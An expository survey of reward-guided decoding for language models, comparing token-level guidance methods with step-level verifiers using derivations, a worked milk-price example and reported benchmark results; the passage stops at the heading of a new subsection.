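# Token-level reward-guided decoding and step-level verifiers for language models

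## How language models write, and where a score can enter

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model's output while the model is still producing it. A second model scores the unfinished text, and the score affects what comes next. The goal may be a correct solution to a mathematics problem, or a reply that people find helpful and harmless. Developers more often pursue these goals through training, which changes the language model's weights. Guided decoding leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can replace the scorer or adjust its influence without retraining the language model, a practical advantage that Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) stress in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*.

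The designs differ mainly in how much text the model writes between scores. Token-level guidance adjusts the probability of every next token, the unit the model writes in, which is usually a word or part of a word. A step-level verifier scores a whole line or paragraph of reasoning. Other designs score blocks of a fixed number of tokens, or score only the complete answer.

### Tokens, prefixes and steps

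Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_{1:t}$ for the prefix, meaning the first $t$ tokens of the answer. Given both, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one. The new token joins the prefix and the computation runs again, until the model produces a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole answer of $T$ tokens is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

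$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{1:t-1})$$

A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature zero, the procedure always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Higher temperatures give more varied answers, which a method needs if it has to choose among several different candidates.

This loop never deletes a token once the model has written it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable. That was true of models in 2021. Current reasoning models often correct a mistake later in the text, but the mistaken line stays in the prefix and still influences later tokens. Much of the interest in scoring text early comes from the way mistakes persist.

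In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out its intermediate work before giving an answer. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with six billion parameters on school-level word problems, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. A step is a stretch of this working that a scorer treats as one unit. Steps are usually divided by the formatting of the text. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) follow the common convention of ending a step at each blank line, and they point out that a blank line may not mark the end of a complete thought.

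One of the problems that Cobbe and colleagues print makes a convenient running example. A farmer's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning and 82 yesterday evening. This morning they gave 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. The farmer sells all but 24 gallons, at 3.50 dollars a gallon. How much money comes in? A correct solution takes four lines:

1. This morning's milk: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
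2. All the milk: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
3. Milk sold: 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
4. Revenue: 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars.

Suppose the model misreads "fewer" and begins with 68 + 18 = 86. It can then do the remaining arithmetic correctly and arrive at 742 dollars.

### Two ways to train a scorer

For qualities such as helpfulness there is no answer key, so developers collect comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model $r(x,y)$ is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, and its training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, after a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

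$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between their scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences count. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged, so a reward of 3.1 has no meaning by itself.

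When an answer is either right or wrong, a developer can train a verifier instead. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each by whether it reached the known final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. Its output is a probability of correctness, which is meaningful on its own. The labels are easy to produce but imperfect, since some solutions reach the right number through bad reasoning and still count as correct. A model like this, which predicts whether the whole answer is correct, is an outcome verifier. A step-level verifier, or process reward model, gives a separate score at the end of each reasoning step and needs labels for the steps.

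### The shared goal

Raising the score as far as possible is a poor objective, because every learned scorer has blind spots and a sufficiently determined search will find them. The usual remedy is to reward high scores and charge for departures from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model as it stood before any steering:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

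The second term is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers $y$ drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the steered model puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full:

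$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Putting both terms of the objective under one average and factoring out $-\beta$ leaves the logarithm of $\pi$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing that product by its sum $Z(x)$ gives a probability distribution, $\pi^{*}$, and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$, an identity also stated in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026). The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$.

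The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta=0.2$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{5}$, or about 148. The missing zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward doesn't affect these probabilities, because a constant added to every answer's reward appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$, and cancels.

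Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty from training because it held back exploration and because rewards based on checking an answer are harder to exploit than rewards learned from preferences. Guided decoding still uses the reference model, with or without the penalty, to supply the candidates.

Sampling from $\pi^{*}$ is harder than writing it down, because the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ strings of just 100 tokens. One can avoid the sum by drawing complete answers from the reference model and accepting each with a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. This method gives the right distribution, but *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that its running time grows with the largest ratio of $\pi^{*}$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$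 over complete answers. If the target doubles the probability of the right token at each of 80 positions, that ratio is $2^{80}$, or more than $10^{24}$.

### From whole answers to prefixes

Doubling the probability of one token is easy, provided something indicates which token to favour. The obstacle is that the reward applies to finished answers. A value function bridges the gap. It is the expected final reward if the reference model continues from a given prefix:

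$$V(x,y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,r(x,y)\;\big|\;y_{1:t}\,\big]$$

$V$ is the average reward of the finished answers that the reference model writes from a given prefix, not a rating of the prefix itself. We can estimate it by sampling rollouts, which are completions from the prefix, and averaging their rewards. When the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, $V$ is the chance that the reference model will finish correctly.

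Suppose the model has just written "68" in the first line of its solution to the milk problem. The probabilities and percentages in this example are invented. The reference model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.8 and the plus sign 0.2. After the minus sign, 90% of rollouts end at 616 dollars. After the plus sign, only 5% do, when the model later corrects the mistake. The value before the choice is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, and choosing the minus sign raises it to 0.9.

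Token-level guidance converts such differences into new probabilities. With a guidance strength $\lambda$, the rule that Mudgal and colleagues derive is

$$\pi_{\lambda}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\,\exp\!\big(\lambda\,V(x,y_{1:t})\big)$$

At $\lambda=0$ the reference model is unchanged. At $\lambda=5$ the odds in favour of the minus sign rise from 4 to 1 to about 280 to 1. The normalising sum now covers a single token, so a computer can evaluate it directly, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. Rashid and colleagues write $\beta$ where Lambert writes $1/\beta$.

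The rule differs from the solution for whole answers, although it has the same form with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. Mudgal and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a narrower problem, which trades the expected gain in value against the KL divergence separately at each token. Rohatgi and colleagues show that reproducing $\pi^{*}$ exactly requires multiplying the reference probability by the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over rollouts, rather than by the exponential of the average reward. In the milk example with $\beta=0.2$, the exact rule gives odds of about 64 to 1, while the plain value function gives odds more than four times as high. Zhang, who treats the same mathematics for training, shows that in general the token-by-token solutions multiply out to the whole-answer solution only if their accumulated normalising constants are the same for every answer. This condition rarely holds,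 and "the" optimal steered model may mean either solution, depending on the paper.

Sampling token by token with exact values avoids the exponential computation needed when only complete answers are scored. Exact values are usually impractical to compute because this requires averaging over all continuations. Practical systems train a model to approximate them, most often by regression on the final rewards of rollouts.

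### Choosing among samples

Several methods use scores without touching the next-token probabilities. Let $N$ be the number of candidates.

Best-of-$N$ samples $N$ full answers from the unmodified reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. The score affects only this final selection.

Beam search keeps several partial answers, samples a few possible next steps for each, and retains the extended answers with the highest scores. It repeats this until the answers are complete, which eliminates low-scoring beginnings early.

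Majority voting samples $N$ solutions and returns the most common final answer, so it needs no scorer. Weighted voting counts each solution's answer in proportion to the solution's score, so a few high-scoring solutions can outvote a larger number of low-scoring ones.

Papers use the term "best-of-$N$" inconsistently. *VersaPRM* (2025) lists weighted voting and best-of-$N$ as separate methods, while *LATTS* (2025) describes best-of-$N$ as a form of weighted vote, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) uses "best-of-N weighted" for the last stage of its beam search. Reported gains over "best-of-$N$" can therefore refer to different baselines.

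### Where a score can act in four lines

If the milk solution takes 80 tokens, a score at every token affects 80 choices. The important choice comes after "68", where the scorer has to distinguish two prefixes that differ by a single sign before the model has written either calculation.

A score at every line affects four choices. The model might propose several versions of the first line, and the scorer compares "68 − 18 = 50" with "68 + 18 = 86", each a finished claim it can check against the question. If the wrong version is kept, the next three lines contain no new error, so a verifier that checks only whether each line follows from the previous ones may pass them all. An accurate value function still gives them low scores, because few continuations will reach the correct answer.

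Each block has a fixed length of $M$ tokens. With $M=16$ there are five choices, and a block can end partway through a calculation, perhaps in the middle of the sum in line two. A block that ends there already contains the fatal sign error and some of its consequences, but the sum has no result yet.

At the end, the scorer is used once, to choose between complete solutions with answers of 616 and 742 dollars. It can use more evidence then than at any earlier point, but the model has already generated every line of the wrong solution. If none of the $N$ samples is correct, selection cannot produce a correct answer.

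### How finely a scorer is trained, and how often it is used

Granularity is the amount of text the model writes between consecutive scores that affect the choice of text. It is a property of the decoding procedure, separate from how finely a developer trained the scorer. Published systems combine the two in most of the possible ways.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to predict success after every token, using the outcome of the whole solution as the label each time. They compared it with a version that made one prediction, after the last token. The token-level version learned more slowly at first but ended up more accurate, while the other soon showed signs of overfitting. At test time, both versions only ranked 100 finished solutions, so the difference came from training alone. Token-level training can therefore help even when the score is used only to choose among finished solutions.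 Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout encourages the verifier to assess the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

Mudgal and colleagues use the same learned value function either to reweight each next token or to pick the best of several sampled blocks of $M$ tokens. Chen and colleagues similarly vary how often they use one step-level verifier, calling it after every $g$ steps. Their procedure is beam search when $g=1$ and best-of-$N$ when $g$ equals the length of the solution.

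Some token-level methods take a reward model trained only to compare complete answers and use it to score every prefix. This is risky because the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers does not constrain the model's scores for incomplete ones. Rashid and colleagues prove that these prefix scores can be arbitrary. In their extreme example, every incomplete prefix scores zero and the last token adds the entire reward. The reward model still ranks complete answers well, but guiding decoding with it leaves the reference model's token probabilities unchanged until the last token.

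## The case for scoring every token

The argument for scoring every token rests mainly on timing. Written tokens stay in the prefix, so the best time to prevent a mistake is before its first token. In the milk problem, a scorer that rates "68 +" far below "68 −" makes the wrong sign unlikely, so the model rarely writes the lines that would have followed from it. With a method that compares finished steps, the model must generate the wrong step before it can be discarded. The argument assumes that the scorer judges incomplete prefixes reasonably well, and the worst case for token-level guidance is a scorer that gives them all zero.

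The procedure also needs only the large model's next-token probabilities, so a small scorer can steer a frozen model that would be too expensive to retrain. A user can combine several goals by adding their scores and change the mix for each reply.

### The rule, one token at a time

For each new token the procedure runs four steps:

1. The frozen model computes its next-token probabilities, and the procedure keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
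2. The scorer rates the prefix that each candidate would create.
3. The procedure multiplies each score by the guidance strength $\lambda$ and adds it to the candidate's log-probability.
4. It converts the sums back into probabilities and samples one token, which joins the prefix.

With $S$ for the score and $v$ for a candidate token, this is

$$s(v)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{1:t-1})+\lambda\,S(x,y_{1:t-1},v),\qquad \pi_\lambda(v)=\frac{e^{s(v)}}{\sum_{u\in\text{top }k}e^{s(u)}}$$

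Adding $\lambda S$ to a log-probability multiplies the probability by $e^{\lambda S}$. When $S$ is the value function, this is the rule from the milk example, restricted to $k$ candidates. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues observe in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) that token-level methods share this form and differ mainly in how they define or approximate the score.

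Suppose someone asks how to deal with people who disagree with them, and the reply so far reads "The best way is to". The table uses invented numbers, with $k=3$ and $\lambda=2$.

| Next token | Base probability | Value | $e^{2V}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| convince | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.32 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| understand | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

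The average value of the chosen token rises from 0.39 to 0.53. "Ignore" still comes up more than a third of the time, because the rule makes low-value tokens rarer without excluding them. "Understand" has the highest value but becomes the most likely token only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.7. A fourth token with an even higher value could not be chosen, because the scorer evaluates only the top $k$ tokens.

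### Predicting an attribute of the finished text

The earliest of these designs had nothing to do with human preferences. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with a chosen attribute $a$, such as formality, and started from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid y_{1:t})\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})$$

A small classifier supplies the first factor, the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, and the frozen model supplies the second. In the notation above, the score is $\log P(a\mid y_{1:t})$ and $\lambda=1$. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein gave every prefix of each labelled text the label of the whole text. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether a text will have the attribute, even before the attribute is visible.

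The poetry experiment shows why the prediction matters. The system had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but the rhyme would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. With three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, the method met all the requirements on 44% of 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets. Unguided GPT-2 Medium never met them all, and a version fine-tuned for the task met them on 21%. Both the guided and the fine-tuned model scored 0.44 on an automatic measure of grammar, down from 0.52 for the unguided model.

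In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), Deng and Raffel (2023) replaced the classifier with a reward model that predicts a number between 0 and 1. They trained it with squared error at every prefix, giving later prefixes more weight. The reward model is unidirectional, so its representation of each token does not depend on later tokens. RAD can therefore store these representations and process only the new token for each candidate, whereas a bidirectional model would have to reprocess the whole text.

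Deng and Raffel used GPT-2 Small, trained on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity, to steer GPT-2 Large. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. On average, this score was lower than for any other method they compared, including several that retrained the language model. But the continuations were at most 20 tokens long, and one offensive word can make a text toxic, so a scorer has to predict much less of the remaining text to judge toxicity here than to judge whether an explanation will be useful.

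### Steering towards human preferences

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applied the same rule to general helpfulness and harmlessness. It scores each extended prefix with an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons of complete answers. A developer who already has such a model can use it without further training, but its prefix scores may be unreliable. ARGS can either sample from the adjusted probabilities or take the highest-scoring token. Taking the highest-scoring token earned higher rewards but produced less varied text.

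In one example, a user asks for general interview advice and has already named several kinds of job. Without guidance, the model asks again what kind of work the user wants. With guidance, it recommends rehearsing answers, dressing appropriately and bringing the right documents.

Controlled Decoding uses the value function as its score. Mudgal and colleagues justify this choice with a per-token objective that trades value against KL divergence:

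$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi}\big[V(x,y_{1:t-1},v)\big]-V(x,y_{1:t-1})\Big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Their theorem states that the token-level rule with $S=V$ is the unique optimum.

Mudgal and colleagues offer two ways to learn $V$. The first, CD-FUDGE, samples answers from the reference model and trains the scorer to predict, at each prefix, the reward that the full answer received. A single outcome is a noisy target. In the milk problem, for example, the prefix "68 −" has a target of 1 in one sample and 0 in another. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the outcomes, which is the value function, and they prove a corresponding convergence result.

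CD-Q, the second way, uses the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average value one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities:

$$V(x,y_{1:t})=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{1:t})\,V(x,y_{1:t},v)$$

Training moves each estimate towards this average, and the estimate for a finished answer towards the answer's actual reward. In the milk problem, the target for "68" would be its true value, 0.73, once the two later estimates are right. CD-Q can learn from answers written by any model, but it needs the reference model's probabilities during training. When Mudgal and colleagues used answer length as the reward, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

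$V$ describes how one particular reference model tends to finish a response, so a new base model strictly needs a new value function. In practice, an existing one may still work. Mudgal and colleagues attached a CD-Q scorer to two other PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it remained effective.

### Scores for the whole vocabulary at once

The methods so far score one candidate at a time. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, give the reward model the same form as a language model, so that a single pass yields a score for every possible next token. The reward of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under a second, trainable distribution $\pi_r$:

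$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})$$

Training uses the usual comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to these sums. Decoding multiplies two next-token distributions and renormalises:

$$\pi_\lambda(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})^{\lambda}$$

Xu and colleagues prove that rewards can be restricted to log-probabilities without meaningful loss of generality. Subtracting $\log\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from any reward $r(x,y)$ gives the logarithm of a probability distribution over answers. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it changes neither the preferences nor the optimal steered model.

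Comparing two long answers still gives little information about which words made the difference. In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that GenARM has to spread one verdict over all the tokens, so neutral words such as "and" can receive high rewards. They first prompt the frozen model in two ways, once to be helpful and once to leave out important information. Tokens whose probability differs strongly between the two prompts probably matter, so they receive a positive reward if they come from the preferred answer and a negative one if they come from the rejected answer. All other tokens get zero. A smaller model then learns from these rewards and guides the frozen one through a product of their distributions, much as in GenARM.

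*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. Its method, FaRMA, alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers and a second loss that pulls each prefix's score towards the highest score reachable with one more token. If every prefix meets this target, then working backwards from the end of the text shows that a prefix's score equals that of its best possible completion, whereas $V$ is an average over completions.

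### Mixing goals while the model runs

One decoder can serve several goals because the decoding rule adds their scores. Yang and Klein added the log-probabilities from their three poetry classifiers, which is correct if the attributes are independent given the text. Rewards don't require this assumption, because the objective is defined as a weighted sum. GenARM raises each goal's distribution to a power the user sets, so the user can move from cautious to permissive replies without retraining. Mudgal and colleagues similarly combined a helpfulness score with a length penalty, although their test selected among blocks of text rather than single tokens.

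GenARM needs a separate reward model for every goal, and separately trained models may conflict when combined. *PARM* (2025) trains a single reward model and blends its goal-specific parts in proportion to the weight the user gives each goal. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) shares all parameters across goals. It computes one set of features, then scales and shifts them according to the user's weights. Training uses new random goal weights at each step, so the model learns to respond to any weighting.

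None of this tells a developer which weights to choose. The answer from Chittepu and colleagues, called LARA, applies when one of the goals is a safety limit. They train a cost model $c$ for harmfulness beside the reward model and guide decoding with

$$r_\mu(x,y)=r(x,y)-\mu\,c(x,y)$$

The developer sets an acceptable average cost, and the method finds the penalty weight $\mu$ that meets it. For each $\mu$, the optimal distribution over complete answers is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r_\mu/\beta)$. Its expected cost never rises as $\mu$ increases, so a binary search can find the right $\mu$ using a small set of prompts with several sampled answers each. This guarantee applies to methods that choose among complete answers. Chittepu and colleagues call the token-level version a heuristic because an exact next-token rule would have to sum over all possible continuations.

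### What the rule reproduces exactly

That sum can be written down, even if nobody can compute it for a real model. Let $W$ be the average exponentiated reward over the reference model's rollouts from a prefix:

$$W(x,y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\Big|\;y_{1:t}\Big]$$

Then sample each token with probability

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\,\frac{W(x,y_{1:t})}{W(x,y_{1:t-1})}$$

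These probabilities add up to one because $W$ before a token is the weighted average of $W$ after it. Multiplying them along an entire answer cancels every intermediate $W$ and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ divided by $W(x)$, the average before any token, which is the constant $Z(x)$. Token-by-token sampling with the true $W$ therefore reproduces the ideal distribution $\pi^*$ exactly.

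FUDGE is the special case in which the exponentiated reward is 1 for texts that have the attribute and 0 for all others, so $W$ is the probability that the text will have the attribute. With a perfect classifier and the full vocabulary, FUDGE samples from the same distribution as generating texts with the reference model and discarding those without the attribute. Yang and Klein note that multiplying the classifier's log-probability by a constant would strengthen the effect but break this equivalence, and they do not do this.

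Controlled Decoding uses $e^{\lambda V}$ in place of $W$. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens the same probability. The first always leads to an answer with reward 0.5, while the second leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have $V=0.5$, so at $\lambda=4$ the per-token rule multiplies both by $e^{2}\approx7.4$ and leaves them equally likely. The whole-answer optimum at the same strength, $\beta=0.25$, weights the first by 7.4 and the second by $(e^0+e^4)/2\approx27.8$, so it favours the second by about 3.8 to 1.

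The optimum favors the uncertain branch because guidance continues after this token. After taking that branch, the sampler can still steer towards the ending worth 1, and with exact weights it reaches it 98% of the time. $V$, however, is calculated as if guidance stopped at this token and the unguided model wrote the rest.

This matters less when the strength $\lambda$ is small, because $\log W$ is then approximately $\lambda V$ plus $\lambda^2/2$ times the variance of the reward. At $\lambda=0.5$, the preference for the uncertain token in the example falls to a ratio of 1.03 to 1. The per-token rule can also steer too much, as it did in the milk problem, where it gave too little weight to the 5% chance of recovering from the plus sign.

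The per-token rule has the advantage that $V$ is much easier to estimate than $W$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.2$, a rollout with full reward counts 148 times as much in $W$ as one with zero reward, so a few high-reward samples can dominate the average.

Rashid and colleagues criticise $V$ in their FaRMA paper with a similar example. One token leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding ranks the second token higher, even though only the first can lead to the best answer. FaRMA's target scores them 6 and 4. Whether this ranking is better depends on the strength of guidance, because the exact weights are higher for the first token when $\lambda$ is above about 0.34 and for the second when it is below.

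Scoring a prefix by its best completion also has a weakness, because the score ignores how likely the model is to write that completion. If the reference model gave the ending worth 6 a one-in-a-million chance, FaRMA's ideal score would still be 6. If the next token decided between the two endings, guidance at $\lambda=1$ would raise the good one's probability to about 14%, and the other 86% of answers would receive a reward of −6.

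GenARM's theorem also concerns complete answers. It shows that a reward written as a log-probability can still define any optimal distribution over complete answers. But the decoder renormalises at each token separately, which rarely produces that distribution, so GenARM's decoding rule is an approximation even with a perfectly trained reward model.

### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

Most tests use HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two replies. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies, trained a reward model of the same size, and guided decoding with $k=10$. Average reward was 19.56% higher than when the model always took the most likely token. They used the same reward model to guide decoding and measure the results, so the increase mainly shows that the search raised the score it was optimizing.

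On 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the guided reply at least as good in 64.33% of cases, and in 54.33% when the comparison was with ordinary top-$k$ sampling. Both figures count ties in ARGS's favour, so if more than about 9% of the top-$k$ comparisons were ties, ARGS lost more of them than it won. Average reward rose with the guidance strength $\lambda$ up to a point and then fell, and replies became less relevant to the prompt.

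Mudgal and colleagues obtained mixed results with PaLM 2-XXS. When the goal was to write longer replies, token-level guidance achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the training methods they tested. It brought little improvement in helpfulness and harmlessness, although the same scorers did much better when used to select whole blocks. This was partly because the scorers were less accurate than the reward model used to train them. Given pairs of complete replies, they picked the one people preferred 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

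Later scorers came closer to matching training. Shen and colleagues report GPT-4o's judgements of responses generated with LLaMA-7B for 300 HH-RLHF prompts. Each entry below is the row method's win rate, counting a tie as half a win. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard training method that changes the language model's weights using preference comparisons directly.

| Method | Against DPO | Against ARGS | Against GenARM |
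|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 26.2% | – | 29.5% |
| GenARM | 52.3% | 70.5% | – |
| LLMdoctor | 61.0% | 76.0% | 62.1% |

ARGS clearly loses to DPO, GenARM roughly matches it, and LLMdoctor beats it. All three guided methods use nearly the same decoding rule, so the quality of their prefix scores probably explains most of the difference between them.

A small scorer can also guide a much larger model. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, LLMdoctor brought a frozen 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model to a length-adjusted win rate of 82.5% against a fixed 7-billion-parameter opponent, compared with 82.0% when the large model was trained with DPO. Shen and colleagues argue that under GenARM-style guidance the large model imitates the small scorer, which would cap its performance.

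The UniARM results only partly fit that concern. Xie and colleagues measured hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a method's range of trade-offs can match or beat. On a dataset that labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, UniARM scored 129 with a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, against 109 for PARM and 98 for GenARM. With a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, UniARM rose only to 132, while GenARM rose about 14%, to 112.

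FaRMA's results are harder to rank. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, average reward was 0.98 without guidance, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding, 1.46 for ARGS, 2.05 for FaRMA and 2.08 for DPO. On HH-RLHF dialogue, FaRMA scored 1.80 and DPO 1.73, but Rashid and colleagues used only 50 prompts, and the standard errors are close to 0.2. The scores come from a separate reward model, which makes the gains more convincing than if the model that guided decoding had also produced the scores.

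The evidence least favourable to scoring every token comes from Chittepu and colleagues, who had no token-level rule of their own to defend because their LARA works with any decoder. They tested ARGS, CD-Q and a variant of ARGS with a scorer trained on prefixes, using 1,024 prompts and a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. When scored with separate reward and cost models, replies from all three were less harmful but also less helpful than those from the fine-tuned model they started from. Choosing the best of several complete answers did better.

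GPT-4o-mini, used as an alternative judge, rated CD-Q considerably more favorably than the main judge did. Both judges ranked CD-Q above the two ARGS variants, whereas Rashid and colleagues had found Controlled Decoding the weakest of the guided methods. Chittepu and colleagues wrote their own version of CD-Q because no code was available, so differences in implementation may explain some of the disagreement.

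Even the 2026 papers tested models from 2023 and 2024, mostly on short conversational replies. Their results support token-level guidance as a lower-compute substitute for preference training when the scorer has been trained to evaluate prefixes. They do not test whether a scorer can detect, from a single token, that a long chain of reasoning is about to go wrong.

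## The case for scoring whole reasoning steps

The first reason to score whole steps is that a step is the smallest unit of reasoning that can be true or false. In the milk solution, the finished line "68 + 18 = 86" contradicts the question, but the plus sign on its own is neither true nor false.

Each reasoning step makes a claim that people can mark as right or wrong, and these labels show where a solution failed. Without them, a verifier learns only that the solution failed and has to infer which part was wrong, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) call a credit-assignment problem in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. On hard problems, most sampled solutions contain an error somewhere, so marking another whole solution "wrong" adds little information. Step labels might show that the first six steps were correct and the seventh was not.

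Step labels can also expose bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give the example of teaching, where a correct answer with a faulty explanation may do more harm than good. Lightman and colleagues argue that scoring steps is also safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, while scoring results alone can reward any reasoning that produces them.

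### Step labels from people

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a school-level word problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained false information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. All steps before it counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. Removing data because of unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems cut the dataset by about a fifth, to 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

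They then used the trained verifier to choose among 96 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model. With the step-level verifier, the final answer was wrong in 14.1% of cases, and 3.5% of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. These figures were 14.8% and 4.4% with an outcome verifier, and 22.3% and 11.4% with a majority vote. The people marking the reasoning disagreed too often to distinguish 3.5% from 4.4%. The outcome verifier's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. On short arithmetic problems, a verifier can apparently learn to check steps without anyone labelling them.

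Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, taken from competitions, and far more labels. Their markers checked each solution step by step and stopped at the first bad step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly chose wrong solutions that the current verifier had rated highly, because it must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2.6.

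With 1,860 sampled solutions for each of 500 test problems, the step-level verifier chose a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome verifier and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead widened as the number of samples grew. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the step-level verifier was correct 72.9% of the time, the outcome verifier 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

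This comparison is not quite fair because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models, using the large step-level verifier to grade the solutions so that both kinds of label covered the same ones. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The same experiment suggests why Uesato and colleagues found a near tie. A few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage appeared only with more step labels.

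### Step labels from rollouts

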